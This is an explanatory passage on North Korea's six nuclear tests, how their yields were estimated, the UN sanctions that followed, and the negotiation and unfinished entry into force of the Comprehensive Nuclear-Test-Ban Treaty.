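Seismometers around the world recorded all six tests. The magnitudes in the table come from the CTBTO's data center, as reported by Kitov (2021) in *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests*. The yields are the ranges of published estimates collected by Voytan, Lay and colleagues (2019) in *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests*.

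| Date | Magnitude | Yield estimates (kilotons) | Detected besides the explosion's seismic waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2006 | 4.1 | 0.5–2 | Radioactive debris in air samples taken by American aircraft; radioactive xenon in Canada |
| May 25, 2009 | 4.5 | 1–10.5 | No radioactive gas |
| February 12, 2013 | 4.9 | 7.5–32.5 | Radioactive xenon in Japan about eight weeks later |
| January 6, 2016 | 4.8 | 2–24.4 | Radioactive xenon in Japan seven weeks later; ground movement measured by satellite radar |
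| September 9, 2016 | 5.1 | 3–115 | A weak aftershock two days later |
| September 3, 2017 | 6.1 | 30–300 | A collapse minutes later; meters of ground movement; traces of radioactive xenon in South Korea |

The xenon matters because seismic waves alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. But reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts must work out where a sample came from. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017) did this for the January 2016 test in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test*, using a model of how winds carry gas. They repeated the calculation with varied weather data to see how uncertain the result was. The xenon measured in Japan was compatible with a delayed leak from Punggye-ri, but this does not prove that it came from there.

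North Korea buried most of its devices far deeper than containment required. It tunneled into the side of a mountain, so a nearly level tunnel could end up under hundreds of meters of rock. Voytan and colleagues estimate that the 2006 device, with a yield of about 1.4 kilotons, was some 430 meters down. The American rule for burial depth gives 136 meters for that yield, and the American minimum was about 183 meters. For the 2017 device, however, they estimate a depth of 710 meters, slightly less than the roughly 770 meters the rule gives for their preferred yield of 250 kilotons.

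### The test of September 3, 2017

Hours before the sixth test, North Korean state media showed the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, inspecting what they called a hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile. After the explosion, they announced that the bomb had worked.

A second seismic event, of magnitude 4.1, followed eight and a half minutes later. Seismologists can tell an explosion from a collapse by working out whether the rock at the source moved outward or inward. *Properties of three seismic events in September 2017* (2017) finds that the first event was mainly an expansion and the second mainly a contraction. The second was probably the roof of the explosion cavity falling in.

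The mountain also moved. *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap* (2018), based on satellite radar images, reports horizontal movement of up to 3.5 meters and half a meter of subsidence. Baek, Jung and Kim (2020), in *Satellite radar observation of large surface collapses*, found up to 5.1 meters of horizontal movement. They compared images from before and after the test to measure how far small patches of ground had shifted. They combined results from 36 patch sizes because small patches show fine detail but give noisy results, and large ones smooth out the peaks. They also found a collapsed area west of the explosion, about 69 centimeters deep and covering more than a third of a square kilometer. Some of the subsidence seemed to follow the tunnels. The images were taken two to four weeks apart, so the measurements include movement from landslides and settling as well as from the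 explosion.

Kitov found 22 reliable aftershocks between January and October 2021, years after the last test, an unusually long sequence for explosions of this size. He attributed them to damaged zones around the last two tests, where broken rock was still falling into the cavities. If the collapse continues upward, it could eventually open a crater at the surface.

### Why the yield estimates differ

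Yield estimates for the 2017 test differ partly because seismologists disagree on its magnitude. The CTBTO gives 6.1 and the US Geological Survey 6.3. With the constants used to convert magnitude to yield at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, these correspond to about 160 and 290 kilotons.

Those constants may not fit Punggye-ri. Voytan and colleagues derived a separate formula for the site:

$$\text{magnitude} = 4.13 + 0.9\,\log_{10}(\text{yield in kilotons})$$

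The American magnitude of 6.3 then gives about 260 kilotons, close to their preferred estimate of 250. But they derived the formula from their own yield estimates, so this agreement is not an independent check on the result. Nobody outside North Korea has measured one of its explosions on site.

Depth is another source of disagreement, because a large, deep explosion can produce the same seismic waves as a smaller, shallower one. Published depths for the 2017 test mostly run from 450 to 800 meters. Kim, Gitterman and Lee, in *Source Depth Determination of the DPRK's Six Nuclear Tests*, put all six at around two kilometers. That is hard to reconcile with the terrain, because the summit is only about 800 meters above the tunnel entrance, so the tunnel would have had to descend more than a kilometer below the entrance.

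Pasyanos (2021), in *Estimating Explosion Yields using Moment Tensor Solutions and Seismic Moment*, avoided magnitudes altogether. He used the seismic moment, a physical measure of how strongly a source deforms the rock around it, which seismologists calculate from slow waves lasting 20 to 50 seconds per cycle. A model of explosions in granite predicts how much moment each joule of energy produces at a given depth. For the 2017 test, the part of the moment that represents expansion was $6.73 \times 10^{16}$ newton-meters and the predicted ratio was 43.6, so

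$$\text{yield} = \frac{6.73 \times 10^{16}}{43.6} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{15}\ \text{joules}$$

or about 370 kilotons. A separate calculation of the moment by other seismologists led to 303. Pasyanos gives both figures an uncertainty of a factor of two, mostly because the moment itself is hard to measure. The choice of explosion model matters as well. Voytan and colleagues used an older model that would have lowered Pasyanos's estimates, although it performed much worse when he tried it on American explosions of known yield.

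*2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests*, an article from the American Geophysical Union, cites a reported US intelligence estimate of 140 kilotons. The usual factor-of-two margin gives a range of 70 to 280 kilotons. Voytan and colleagues estimate 148 to 328 kilotons from high-frequency waves, and the satellite study estimates 120 to 304 kilotons for a depth of 450 meters. The test therefore probably exceeded 150 kilotons, the limit Washington and Moscow had accepted for themselves, but the evidence does not rule out a smaller explosion.

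The relative sizes of the tests are much more certain, because the waves from all six traveled through nearly the same rock to the same stations. Voytan and colleagues' preferred figures make the 2017 explosion about 13 times as large as the one before it. But yield alone cannot confirm that the device was a hydrogen bomb, because in 1952 the United States got 500 kilotons from a bomb that used only fission.

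### Why the response came from the Security Council

The Limited Test Ban Treaty would have allowed these tests if their debris had stayed inside North Korea. Some of it apparently escaped, and on a strict reading the xenon that reached Canada and Japan could have put a treaty member in breach. But the superpowers had tolerated far larger leaks, so governments probably would not have treated traces of gas as the main offense. The 150-kiloton limit did not apply to North Korea either.

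The Security Council could act without relying on any of these treaties. North Korea joined the United Nations in September 1991, and Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges every member to carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII lets the Council impose measures when it finds a threat to peace, including economic sanctions under Article 41. The Council could therefore impose a test ban that North Korea had not accepted, even after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

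The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 five days after North Korea's first test. The resolution demanded that North Korea conduct no further nuclear tests or ballistic missile launches, retract its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and abandon its nuclear weapons and programs completely, verifiably and irreversibly. The ban covers every nuclear test, including fully contained ones. No treaty in force binds any other nuclear-armed state to such a broad ban.

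The demands are binding on North Korea, and the sanctions require other states to stop certain kinds of trade with it. The table lists the resolutions that introduced the main sanctions. The Council adopted all of them unanimously, with China and Russia voting in favor.

| Resolution | Adopted | Prompted by | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | First test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and nuclear and missile goods, and on luxury exports to North Korea; asset freezes |
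| 1874 | June 2009 | Second test | Wider arms embargo; cargo inspections; a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
| 2094 | March 2013 | Third test | Bans on financial services and cash transfers that could support the weapons programs |
| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth test and a satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo to and from North Korea; limits on its coal and iron exports |
| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth test | A yearly cap on coal exports of about $400 million or 7.5 million tonnes, whichever is lower |
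| 2371 | August 2017 | Long-range missile launches | Full bans on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth test | A ban on textile exports; a yearly cap of 2 million barrels on refined oil imports |
| 2397 | December 2017 | Long-range missile launch | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels; North Korean workers abroad to go home within two years |

For the first ten years, the sanctions mainly targeted weapons, the people who made them and luxuries for the elite. From 2016, the Security Council targeted the country's export income as a whole. In Resolution 1874, it also called on North Korea to join the CTBT, although the United States and China, which both voted for the resolution, had not ratified the treaty themselves.

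The Security Council can impose sanctions, as it did on North Korea, only when no permanent member is willing to block them. It could not have sanctioned France or China for their tests, because each could have vetoed the resolution. India and Pakistan had no veto, but the Council condemned their 1998 tests without imposing sanctions.

### The threat to test over the Pacific

In September 2017, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "totally destroy" North Korea if forced to defend itself or its allies. Kim promised a severe response. His foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, told reporters in New York that the response might be a hydrogen bomb test over the Pacific, but that he did not know what Kim had decided. A month later, another North Korean diplomat told CNN that the world should take the minister's words literally.

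Japan's government called the threat unacceptable, and its defense minister warned that a missile carrying the bomb might pass over Japan. North Korea had fired two missiles over the country in the previous four weeks. US Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said such a test would be shockingly irresponsible.

The threatened test would have been the first in the atmosphere since China's in 1980, and North Korea's first of a kind that the 1963 treaty forbids. It was still unsettled whether customary international law barred states outside the treaty from conducting such a test, but Resolution 1718 prohibited North Korea from conducting any nuclear test. North Korea did not carry out the threat, and on November 29, after launching its largest missile so far, it declared its nuclear force complete.

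### Closing and reopening Punggye-ri

On April 20, 2018, a week before meeting South Korea's president, Kim announced an end to nuclear and long-range missile tests. He told a party meeting that the tests had achieved their purpose and the site was no longer needed. On May 24, North Korea blew up the site's tunnel entrances in front of foreign journalists but did not invite inspectors, who might have checked how much of the tunnels survived.

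Blocking a tunnel's entrance does not destroy the tunnel. 38 North, an American research group, analyzed satellite images in *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2021) and judged that North Korea could probably reopen the site if the tunnels were intact, but saw no attempt to do so. Kim had already said at the end of 2019 that he no longer felt bound by the moratorium.

The repairs began in early 2022. When satellite images first showed construction, American analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post thought the site was many months, if not years, from being ready, but they probably overestimated the time needed. According to VOV World, the IAEA reported that North Korea began digging at Tunnel 3 that March and had possibly finished by May, and the agency considered the reopening itself a violation of Security Council resolutions. 38 North's *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022)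 describes how workers left the rubble in the old entrance and dug a new one.

CSIS's *Recent Activity Observed at Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Facility* (2024) reported troops and cleared roads near Tunnel 3 but no activity at the other three tunnels, whose entrances had collapsed. It found no sign of an imminent test. In March 2025, the US director of national intelligence said North Korea was probably ready to test on short notice, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korean leader has 'no intention' of negotiating away nuclear weapons* (2025).

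In its September 2026 statement, the European Union still describes the site as prepared to support a test. Meanwhile, North Korea is making more material for bombs. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that builders finished the outside of another extension to the Yongbyon uranium enrichment plant by late October. The IAEA has to rely on satellite images and open sources because its inspectors have had no access to the country since 2009. A week after that report, Kim inspected warhead designs and reaffirmed his commitment to building nuclear weapons, according to Zwirko's *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* (2026).

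### The end of the expert panel

The Council has not agreed on new sanctions against North Korea since 2017. In May 2022, China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have tightened the existing sanctions after a series of missile launches. On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel. China abstained, and the other thirteen members voted in favor. The panel stopped work at the end of April.

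The panel had investigated smuggling, the theft of cryptocurrency and, more recently, North Korean arms shipments to Russia for the war in Ukraine. Russia argued that the sanctions were outdated and should have an end date, but it also had an obvious interest in ending an inquiry into its own conduct. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement that October, but it works outside the UN, without a mandate from the Council.

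The sanctions remain legally in force because lifting them would take a new resolution. But the European Union complains that Russian officials now call North Korea's denuclearization a "closed issue", despite the resolutions Russia voted for.

### Did sanctions affect testing?

The first evidence that sanctions did not work is that North Korea conducted five more tests after Resolution 1718. It conducted two of them in 2016 and its largest in 2017, as the Council was adopting much harsher measures. When it stopped, it said it had finished its testing program. This was partly propaganda but plausible, since a country with a working high-yield design gains less from each further test.

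But the strongest sanctions were new when Kim announced the moratorium, and China, which accounted for most of North Korea's trade, had drastically cut its imports from the country. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim asked Trump to lift the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. North Korea's foreign minister said afterward that his government had offered in return to dismantle the Yongbyon complex and promise in writing to end nuclear and long-range missile tests permanently. The talks failed, in part because the United States wanted more than Yongbyon. Still, the offer suggests that sanctions had made North Korea willing to accept a permanent test ban in exchange for relief.

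Sanctions are unlikely to explain the whole pause in nuclear testing. The resolutions forbid both missile launches and nuclear tests, but North Korea resumed long-range missile launches in 2022 and has not resumed nuclear tests. It also did not test a nuclear device after Russia shut down the expert panel and enforcement weakened. Something specific to nuclear testing is probably holding it back. It may already have the data it needs, or it may fear that China, which tolerated the missiles, would react much more strongly to a nuclear explosion near its border. That fear could be a fear of sanctions, since China could damage North Korea's economy more than any other country could.

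## The 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests and the states that keep it out of force

North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state under a binding order to stop all nuclear tests, including underground ones. To end underground testing everywhere, governments first tried to amend the Limited Test Ban Treaty. When that failed, they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions in every environment. By September 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it. It is still not in force because the 44 states named in its text must all ratify it first, and nine have not.

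### The attempt to amend the 1963 treaty

Any party to the Limited Test Ban Treaty can propose an amendment, and if a third of the parties ask for a conference, the three original parties must convene one. Nobody had used this rule until Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, built a campaign around it. A letter in the records of the Conference on Disarmament (1988), the negotiating body in Geneva, shows that on August 5, 1988, the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary, Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka and Yugoslavia proposed an amendment to extend the ban to underground tests. Venezuela joined them within two weeks. According to Peace Magazine, the request for a conference passed the one-third mark in March 1989, when Tanzania and Papua New Guinea joined.

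The method's main attraction was that an amendment, once in force, binds every party. India, Israel and Pakistan were all parties to the treaty, so the amendment could have bound them even if they had voted against it, although they could then have left on three months' notice. It would not have bound China or France, which were not parties.

The United States and Britain, as original parties, could each veto the proposed amendment to the 1963 treaty, and they made clear before the conference met in New York in January 1991 that they would. The sponsors therefore never put the amendment to a decisive vote. Instead they proposed that the conference's president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, keep consulting governments and reconvene the meeting at a suitable time. Rebecca Johnson, who campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace and later reported on the CTBT talks from Geneva, records in *Unfinished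 Business* (2009) that 74 states voted for this proposal, the United States and Britain voted against it, and 19 abstained. The veto did not apply because the decision was only procedural.

A month later a British minister told the House of Lords that "the majority of participants" had adopted the decision, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament. He did not mention that Britain had opposed it. At the United Nations later that year, the British delegate said his country would have to continue some underground tests for the foreseeable future. Britain conducted its last test that November.

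### The moratoriums of the 1990s

The nuclear powers stopped testing one at a time, by announcing moratoriums that they could end whenever they liked.

| State | Moratorium from | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | October 1991 | Russia extended it |
| France | April 1992 | Six more tests from September 1995 to January 1996, then a permanent end |
| United States | October 1992 | President Clinton extended it in July 1993 |
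| Britain | October 1992, in effect | It lost the use of the Nevada test site |
| China | July 30, 1996 | China says it has kept it; the United States disputes this |
| India and Pakistan | 1998, after their tests | Neither has tested since |
| North Korea | April 2018 | Kim Jong Un said at the end of 2019 that he no longer felt bound, but has not tested |

Few people expected the early moratoriums to last. A leaked memo from February 1992 showed that the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, was willing to resume testing in the Arctic. He backed down after campaigners publicized the memo. In France, where the Green Party had just won almost 15 percent of the vote in regional elections, President Mitterrand said that the country would have to keep providing for its defense if the other powers were stubborn. This suggests that he expected them to keep testing and give him a reason to resume.

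The American moratorium made it much harder for other countries to resume testing. President George H. W. Bush opposed it, but its supporters in Congress attached it to a spending bill with money for Texas and other states he needed in the coming election, and he signed the bill. The law stopped testing for nine months, then allowed up to 15 tests before September 30, 1996, and banned them after that date unless another country tested. In 1993 most of President Clinton's senior officials were ready to conduct at least some of the 15 tests. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, insisted on hearing from the weapons laboratories first and concluded that the stockpile did not need the tests. Clinton extended the moratorium. India's tests in 1998 met the law's condition for lifting the ban, so the decision not to test has since been a matter of presidential policy.

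Britain had to stop testing as well, because it had tested only in Nevada since 1962. It had a test ready there when Congress halted testing, and its officials lobbied in Washington for months to be allowed to carry it out.

China was then the only one of the five still testing. On October 5, 1993, VERTIC, a small research group in London, used public seismic data and satellite images to identify a Chinese test and published the details within hours. The Chinese government first suggested that it had been an earthquake, then admitted the test the next day. Johnson credits the publicity with China's first public commitment to a complete ban by 1996. VERTIC's work also showed that outsiders could detect an underground test with modest resources.

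### What "zero yield" means

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the CTBT in January 1994. The treaty's main provision bars each party from ever setting off a nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for any other purpose. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and for the first year and a half of negotiations the nuclear powers tried to keep some very small ones legal. Officials in Washington argued for a threshold of one kiloton, and later for 500 tons.

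In August 1995 a panel of senior American scientists known as JASON reported that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep existing weapons safe. Campaigners argued that a 500-ton limit would let designers test new warheads. On August 11, the day after France accepted Australia's wording for a complete ban, Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". Britain made the same commitment in September. China accepted a zero-yield ban in March 1996 and Russia did so in May, when its ambassador said that the treaty would ban explosions "without any 'thresholds'". The American weapons laboratories gave their support in return for a large research program to maintain warheads without testing. Clinton also reserved the right to leave the treaty if a critical weapon could no longer be certified without a test.

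"Zero yield" cannot mean that no nuclear energy at all is released, because some atoms in a piece of plutonium are always splitting. The boundary depends on whether the splitting feeds itself. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes $k$ more on average, then after $n$ rounds the number of splits per round has changed by a factor of

$$k^n$$

The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the CTBT to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty. This puts the limit at $k = 1$, where $k$ is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. With $k$ at 0.9, the fission rate falls to less than one percent of its original level after 50 rounds, while with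 $k$ at 1.1 it grows 117-fold. The limit allows subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives squeeze plutonium but $k$ stays below one. It bans hydronuclear experiments, in which $k$ briefly rises above one, though the nuclear energy released may equal only a kilogram or two of TNT.

The legal limit is clear enough, but other countries cannot tell from a distance whether an experiment stays within it. The chemical explosives in a hydronuclear experiment can release more energy than the plutonium, and both together are far too weak for distant seismometers to detect. The United States has said since 2019 that Russia carried out secret tests of this sort, which Russia denies. At a United Nations event on October 8, 2026, the American official Christopher Yeaw accepted that all five powers had agreed on the strict standard but argued that the treaty's monitoring could not verify compliance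 with it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes his presentation.

Yeaw is right about the smallest experiments. This is a serious flaw only if a country can learn a lot from them. JASON's finding suggests that states with a long testing record gain little from them, at least for maintaining old warheads. The finding is weaker evidence about a country trying to design new ones.

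### The monitoring network

Negotiators designed the treaty's monitoring network to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere on Earth. When complete, it will have 337 facilities in 89 countries, and about 90 percent of them are already operating.

| Facilities | Number | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Waves through the ground, recorded and sent continuously |
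| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | The same waves, with data sent on request to pinpoint an event |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air; 40 also measure gases such as xenon |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Sound waves in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Laboratories | 16 | Samples from the radionuclide stations |

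Eleven stations are enough to monitor the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometers underwater with little loss. Analysts can also check data from one type of station against data from another. Seismometers can locate an explosion within minutes, but the radioactive gas that would show it was nuclear may take days or weeks to reach a station, if it arrives at all.

The stations send their data to a center in Vienna, and negotiators argued until May 1996 about what the center should do with it. The United States favored cheap, limited processing. Poorer countries objected that they would then have to pay for their own experts or rely on other governments' interpretations. Germany was the first Western ally to back them publicly. Under the compromise, the center screens events by standard criteria and helps governments with technical analysis, but the governments decide whether an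 event was a nuclear test. This is partly why the organization in Vienna described the signals without accusing or clearing anyone when it was asked about the alleged Chinese test of June 2020.

### Inspections, and a rehearsal in Namibia

If instrument readings are inconclusive, a party to the CTBT can request an on-site inspection. In the early 1960s, the superpowers could not agree whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The CTBT sets no annual limit. Instead, an Executive Council of 51 states must decide on each request within four days.

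One of the last disputes was over how many votes an inspection would need. Some governments wanted each inspection to go ahead unless the council stopped it, so that inspectors would arrive before the evidence faded. Aftershocks die down, and radioactive xenon decays within weeks. China feared spying and wanted to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 of the council's 51 votes. In August 1996 China and the United States settled on 30. Any 22 members can therefore block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

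An inspection can cover up to 1,000 square kilometers. Besides aftershocks and xenon, the team would look for radioactive argon, craters, disturbed ground, underground cavities, and freshly dug rock. The inspected state can shield military secrets that have nothing to do with testing, but it must give the team enough access to judge whether it complied with the treaty.

None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, so the organization in Vienna practices inspections. From October 10 to November 20, 2026, about 250 people from more than 60 countries rehearsed one in the Erongo region of Namibia. They brought about 150 tonnes of equipment and set up a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). They searched about 900 square kilometers for planted sites, and the exercise cost 150 million Namibian dollars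 (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). The organization had held similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

One group played the inspectors, others played the government under suspicion, and others played the governments that requested the inspection. Nobody used nuclear material. The organization's head, Robert Floyd, explained the setup in an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). He also confirmed that Russian experts took part, three years after their government withdrew its ratification.

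### How 44 states got a veto

Most negotiators paid little attention to the entry-into-force rule until the last few months of the talks. Such rules had been easy to settle in earlier treaties. The 1963 treaty needed three ratifications, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65.

Britain, Russia and China wanted a stricter rule for the CTBT's entry into force. They saw the treaty mainly as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and they most wanted to bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programs and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the CTBT could take effect without those three, they might never join. In March 1996 British diplomats suggested a formula that would in effect have required ratification by the five recognized nuclear powers and these three countries. It offended almost everyone, including Israel and India, which objected to being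 singled out, and Egypt and other Arab states, which did not want the treaty to treat Israel as a nuclear power.

The chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, needed to list all eight without saying why. His first list, in May, named the 37 states that would host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network. In June he proposed a way to bring the treaty into force after five years despite a holdout, but Britain, China, Pakistan and Russia rejected it. His final list named the 44 states that were members of the newly enlarged Conference on Disarmament and also had nuclear reactors, according to the IAEA. It left out Iraq, because the United States insisted, and Yugoslavia, which was barred from taking part in the conference.

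With 179 ratifications on record, it is possible to see which of the rejected formulas would by now have brought the treaty into force.

| Ratifications required | Proposed by | Met by 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | Yes |
| Any 60 states | Australia and Indonesia | Yes |
| Any 65 states | India, in August 1996 | Yes |
| 40 states, including the five recognized nuclear powers | Sweden | No |
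| The five, plus India, Israel and Pakistan | Britain, informally | No |
| 37 states hosting key monitoring facilities | Ramaker, in May 1996 | No |
| 44 named states with reactors | Ramaker, in June 1996 (adopted) | No |

Some governments saw the danger of making the treaty depend on India's ratification. The United States had suggested letting states that had ratified meet after two years and waive the ratification requirement, provided all five nuclear powers had ratified. In June 1996 George Perkovich, an American expert on India's nuclear policy, circulated a memo warning that the requirement was self-defeating because India was unlikely to sign. Clinton then persuaded the British prime minister, John Major, to be more flexible, but the new instructions reached Geneva too late. Johnson also reports a former American official's recollection of a Russian memo proposing that the five powers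 sign first and open the treaty to others afterward, as in 1963. If the memo existed, Russia did not really need India's ratification, and Ramaker could have risked a looser rule.

The final text lets states that have ratified hold conferences on how to speed up the process, but the conferences cannot waive the list or impose penalties.

### India's objection

India was the first country to call for a halt to testing, in 1954. By 1996 it wanted the treaty to include a deadline for eliminating all nuclear weapons. It argued that the established powers had finished their tests, could keep improving their weapons in laboratories, and were now trying to stop everyone else from testing. France and China had made a similar argument against the 1963 treaty. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, also said that a rule requiring India's ratification would infringe its sovereign right to decide whether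 to join.

The second complaint was legally weaker, because the treaty does not oblige any of the 44 states to sign. It had more political force, since the other states clearly meant to pressure India. Ghose warned in June that India would not accept such language, and in August she proposed letting any 65 states bring the treaty into force, which would have allowed it to start without India.

Other governments suspected, with some evidence, that India mostly wanted an excuse to keep its own options open. Reports in late 1995 described preparations for a test in Rajasthan. The next prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, reportedly authorized tests in May 1996, during a government that lasted less than two weeks, and carried them out after he returned to office in 1998. A less strict rule for entry into force probably would not have persuaded India to join, but it would have ended India's power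 to delay the treaty.

India used the Conference on Disarmament's consensus rule to block the treaty that August. Belgium got around this by having the text issued as an official conference document, and Australia took that document to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. On September 10, 1996, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign and that the treaty would never take effect with such a rule for entry into force.

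### Three ratifications compared with forty-four

The 1963 treaty took effect 66 days after its signing. France and China stayed out and went on to test in the atmosphere, but they could not stop the treaty from binding the states that joined. If the Soviet Union had insisted on its first draft, which required a French signature, de Gaulle could have kept the treaty out of force, as India and others have done with the CTBT.

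Supporters of the strict rule were right that under a looser one, the states that joined would have given up testing while India, Pakistan or China remained free to continue, as happened after 1963. Some British officials also hoped that Pakistan would sign if it knew the treaty could not bind it before it bound India, and that India would then be reluctant to stay out alone. Pakistan voted for the text but refused to sign until India did.

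The strict rule also gives hesitant states less reason to ratify quickly. When the Chemical Weapons Convention was about to take effect in April 1997, the Clinton administration told the Senate that the United States would lose influence over the convention's new organization if it was not among the first members, and the Senate agreed to ratify. A country that delays ratifying the CTBT faces no such deadline and loses no influence, because the treaty's organization cannot start its full work without that country.

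Still, a looser rule for entry into force would have solved less than the table of formulas suggests. If any 65 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have bound Britain, France and, until it chose to leave, Russia. It would not have bound the United States or China unless they ratified it, and until then inspectors could not have demanded access to the test sites in Nevada and at Lop Nur.

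### The nine missing states

Nine states keep the treaty out of force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States signed it in 1996 but have no ratification in effect. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also lists Indonesia, but Indonesia ratified in 2012.

The American refusal to ratify has probably mattered most. Clinton was the first to sign the treaty, but on October 13, 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which needed 67 votes in favor. Republican senators argued that the treaty would make it harder to modernize the arsenal and that other countries would cheat undetected. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* notes that the Senate had not rejected a security treaty since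 the Treaty of Versailles. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never brought it to a vote. The first Trump administration said it would not ask the Senate to reconsider, and Joe Biden supported the treaty but did not press for ratification.

Several of the other states cite a rival as a reason for staying out. Pakistan is waiting for India, and Egypt's position is linked to Israel's nuclear weapons. China has never formally said that it is waiting for the United States, but it has little reason to ratify first.

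Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In October 2023 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia could withdraw its ratification because the United States had never ratified, and on November 2 he signed the law withdrawing it. Russia remains a signatory and still runs its monitoring stations. The withdrawal changed few of Russia's obligations because the treaty was not in force, but it set a precedent for revoking ratification and raised from eight to nine the number of states that must still ratify before the treaty can take effect.

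### What a signature obliges a state to do

States that have signed but not ratified the CTBT still have the usual duty not to defeat its object and purpose. It is easier to say which acts would do that than with many treaties, because the CTBT's purpose is to end nuclear explosions. On September 15, 2016, the five recognized nuclear powers said in a joint statement that any nuclear test would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The UN Security Council took note of the statement in Resolution 2310 that month, as Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) recounts.

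A Russian, American or Chinese test would therefore break an existing legal duty, but that duty is weaker than a treaty in force. A signatory does not have to admit inspectors. It can also free itself by making clear that it no longer intends to join, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court. If the CTBT were in force, a party that wanted to withdraw would have to give six months' notice and explain what extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The duty also does not bind India, Pakistan or North Korea, which never signed.

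The United States has not renounced its signature. In February 2026, when it accused China of conducting a secret test in 2020, it said that such tests violated China's commitments. If signing the treaty bound China, it also binds the United States.

### The threats to resume testing

On October 30, 2025, President Trump wrote that because of other countries' testing programs he had told "the Department of War to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and some people thought Trump meant missiles, which the military tests regularly. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then denied that any nuclear explosions were planned. A few days after Trump's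 post, Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on preparing for Russian tests.

Neither country has conducted an announced nuclear explosion since. In September 2026 the Arms Control Association's director said that the administration had taken no active steps toward one that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring the option. Lederer reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had warned at the end of August that "even contemplating such a course is dangerous" because one test could lead to others.

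Some officials have sought ways to check the test sites before the treaty takes effect. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. The detectors could show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself, which distant seismometers cannot do, but they would not reveal undeclared experiments. On May 1, 2026 Britain, France and the United States proposed talks with Russia and China on similar measures.

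The five met in New York in the week of October 5 and published nothing about what they discussed. On October 6 CNN reported that the Trump administration had considered test-site visits with China, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories instead. On October 8 the American mission to the UN advertised Yeaw's presentation by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Several diplomats described the event as confrontational. On October 9 senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that China had not proposed any reciprocal visits.

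## What the absence of nuclear-armed states cost the 1963 treaty

China and France account for about 7 percent of the explosive yield of all atmospheric nuclear tests, and for every declared atmospheric test since the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. Their absence from the treaty allowed some additional fallout, though far less than its members had already produced. It also delayed when a ban on atmospheric tests could become general international law, binding every state. The treaty's members kept testing and new states acquired the bomb mainly because the treaty allowed underground tests, and French and Chinese signatures would not have changed that.

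### Seven percent of the yield, all of the later tests

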